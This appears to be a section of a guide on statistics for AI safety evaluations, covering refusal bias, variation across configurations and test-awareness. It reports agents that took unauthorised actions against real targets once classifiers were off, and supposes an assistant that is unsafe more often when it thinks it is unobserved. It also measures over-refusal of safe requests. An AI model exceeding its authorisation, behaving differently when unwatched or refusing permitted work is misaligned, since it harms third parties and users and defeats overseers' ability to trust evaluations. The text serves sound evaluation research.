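### System prompts and refusals

A system prompt can lower an unsafe-response rate in two ways. It might help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might make the model refuse more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into the matching point on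 a standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

The researchers tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity and in several wordings. The average c was 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering. Every model refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing. d′ differed less between kinds of prompt, and the differences were not consistent across models.

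The formulas can be turned round to give z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. With d′ at 2.4, close to the averages they report, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing ones raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. (A response that isn't a refusal may still be safe, for example if the model asks what the user intends.)

Two weaknesses make it harder to generalise from the experiment. The three best-known commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual results are imprecise. The main statistical analysis also includes no interactions between model, prompt type and clarity, so it doesn't estimate how much the effect of a system prompt differs between models.

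Results in *PsychoSafe* (2026) fit the same pattern. Adding a safety-oriented system prompt raised one model's refusal rate from 59.0% to 78.5% on unsafe requests and from 13.2% to 24.0% on safe ones. By the formulas above, c fell from 0.44 to −0.04, while d′ rose only from 1.34 to 1.50, which could be due to chance. If an evaluator reported only the unsafe requests, the prompt would seem to have clearly improved the model's judgement.

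### Internet on, classifiers off

Evaluators sometimes choose a configuration because it is more dangerous than the one users get. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026 when it tested seven models on breaking into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block misuse. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

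One confirmed case in this configuration is enough to establish that current agents can behave this way without being told to. The runs don't show how often the behaviour will occur in products, because the public can't use these models in this configuration and because, in some runs, an error in the task instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI says that it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other conditions. It used the permissive settings in all 122 runs, so comparing those runs can't show how much internet access and the missing classifiers each contributed.

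The 19 unauthorised actions that AISI catalogued in the ten runs were not all independent. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, mostly from one sustained line of activity, and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents also found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the ten runs were not fully independent either.

The uncertainty depends heavily on which events an analyst counts as independent. Suppose AISI repeated all 122 runs many times in the same configuration. If the 19 actions were independent, the 95% interval for the average number of actions per repetition would be about 11 to 30. If the ten affected runs were the independent events, the interval for the average number of affected runs would be about 5 to 18. If all nine affected runs of Mythos 5 were one connected event, there would be only two independent events,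 with an interval of about 0.2 to 7. A count of two is probably too pessimistic, but 19 is clearly too many.

The results a developer announces can also depend on which safeguards were on. OpenAI built an evaluation after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The 48% doesn't describe Sol as customers use it. An evaluator could attribute the whole difference to the newer model only if both models had the same safeguards.

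### Varying a few settings deliberately

An evaluator can choose a few settings that matter, test every combination and treat the settings as fixed effects. For example, the evaluator could send the same 200 requests to the assistant under all four combinations of web access (on or off) and safeguards (on or off).

| | No web access | Web access | Effect of web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 10% | 11% | 1 point |
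| Safeguards off | 14% | 25% | 11 points |

The effect of web access is 11 points without safeguards and 1 point with them, so the average of 6 points is wrong for both kinds of customer. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 10 points. If this difference varies between requests with a standard deviation of 30 points, including chance variation between runs, its standard error is 30/√200, or 2.1 points, and the 95% interval is 5.8 to 14.2. The evaluator can conclude that web access is more dangerous without safeguards and expect this to hold for other requests like these. The result is not evidence about a third setting, such as a different system prompt.

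With six two-valued settings, testing a well-chosen half of the 64 combinations is enough to estimate the effect of every setting and the interaction between every pair, as long as interactions among four or more settings are negligible. If the evaluator knows how many customers use each configuration, they can then reweight the results to match that mix.

Gringras ran a large experiment of this kind and registered the main hypotheses in advance. It compared direct requests with three agent harnesses across six models and four safety benchmarks, and produced 60,112 scored responses. One harness let the model work in steps with simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate calls of the model and combined the answers.

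On average, the first two harnesses changed the share of safe responses by less than one percentage point. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), but the effect ranged from a fall of 15.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to a rise of 0.9 for Llama 4. The models differed most on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's beliefs. Map-reduce changed the average score on this test by only 0.4 points, but it made Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

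Some of the fall under map-reduce probably comes from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the calls that handled parts of a question rarely included the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. A product whose users ask open questions has no answer options to lose, so the 7.3-point fall may overstate the harm map-reduce would do there.

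Gringras also found that the harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in individual responses, about a thirtieth as much as the choice of benchmark. But the four average scores (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a standard deviation of about 3 points. The ordinary standard error for one model in one configuration, with about 2,600 questions, is less than 1 point, so the choice of harness could easily be the larger source of error in a single score.

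### Assuming a variance

An evaluator who has tested only one configuration and can't test more can only assume a variance across configurations, as Yarkoni did for videos, or find the claim's tipping point, which is the amount of variation at which the claim would fail.

In the running example, the unsafe-response rate is 10% with a standard error of about 1.8 points for new requests. Suppose a developer wants to claim that the average rate over all the configurations its customers will use is under 15%. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rate between configurations.

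1. The upper end of the 95% interval is 10 + 1.96 × √(1.8² + σ²).
2. This has to be below 15, so the square root has to be below 5/1.96, or 2.55.
3. Squaring both sides gives 3.24 + σ² < 6.51, so σ has to be below about 1.8 points.

Even with an unlimited number of requests, the claim would fail if σ exceeded 2.55.

A customer cares about their own configuration, not the average. The tested configuration may be better than average and the customer's worse, so the variance between configurations counts twice. The square root in step 1 becomes √(1.8² + 2σ²), and the tipping point falls to about 1.3 points.

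| Assumed σ | Upper end for the average configuration | Upper end for one new configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 1 point | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| 1.8 points | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| 3 points | 16.9% | 19.0% |

The studies above give some idea of whether 1.8 points is a lot. In *V³AST-Bench*, a single model's harm rates varied by about 4.9 points across three harnesses, but they averaged 55%, and rates near the middle of the scale can move further than rates near zero. If a new harness shifts the log-odds by a similar amount when the rate is 10%, the equivalent variation is roughly 2 points. Chance variation inflates that estimate, but it is also biased downwards because it covers only three harnesses with similar permissions and leaves out customers' own system prompts.

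The plausible range for σ therefore includes the tipping point, so the developer shouldn't claim a rate under 15% for all its customers. "Under 20%" is much easier to defend, since σ would have to exceed 4.8 points for the claim to fail for the average, or 3.4 points for a single new configuration. The developer could instead limit the 15% claim to the tested configuration, or test several more configurations and estimate σ rather than assume it.

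The calculation also assumes that the rates in different configurations follow a normal distribution, and GLM-5.3's results show why relying on that is risky. Its harm rates in the other four harnesses ranged from 28.4% to 45.5%, which would have given little reason to expect 77.0% in Codex. The calculation also doesn't cover a customer who switches off the safeguards, because that customer is not a random draw from typical customers. An evaluator should test configurations without safeguards separately, however small σ appears to be.

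### Being a test

Unlike the real product, every configuration an evaluator tries is part of a test, and a model may notice this and behave differently. Feng and colleagues point out that the bias could go in either direction. An agent that believes its competence is being tested may put finishing the task before safety, while one that believes its safety is being tested may refuse more than it would in real use. They removed obvious signs of a benchmark from their tasks but did not measure whether the agents still noticed they were being tested. AISI also can't be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

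In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, described earlier, GPT-5.2 could reliably tell standard tests from real conversations when asked. If a model also acted on the difference without being asked, a standard test would contain almost no information about how the model behaves in use.

Suppose an assistant tells the two apart about as well as GPT-5.2 did, and has an unsafe-response rate of 10% when it believes it is being tested and 40% when it doesn't. If it correctly recognises 99% of test requests, its measured rate is

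0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 40 = 10.3%

If it mistakes only 5% of real requests for tests, its rate in use is

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 40 = 38.5%.

An assistant that ignored the difference and always had a rate of 10% would get almost the same test result. Adding requests, wordings, judges or harnesses wouldn't distinguish the two assistants, because all of them would still be part of a test. The running example's interval of 6.5% to 13.5% wouldn't support "under 15%" if the rate were just 1.5 points higher in use than in tests, even with no variation between configurations.

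An evaluator can vary how much its requests look like a test, for example by sending the same requests in an obvious exam format and in the style of ordinary users. A large difference in the results would show that the format matters, but a small one would be harder to interpret, because the model might treat both versions as tests or neither. To measure the rate of a behaviour in real use directly, the developer has to score a random sample of the assistant's responses to real users after release.
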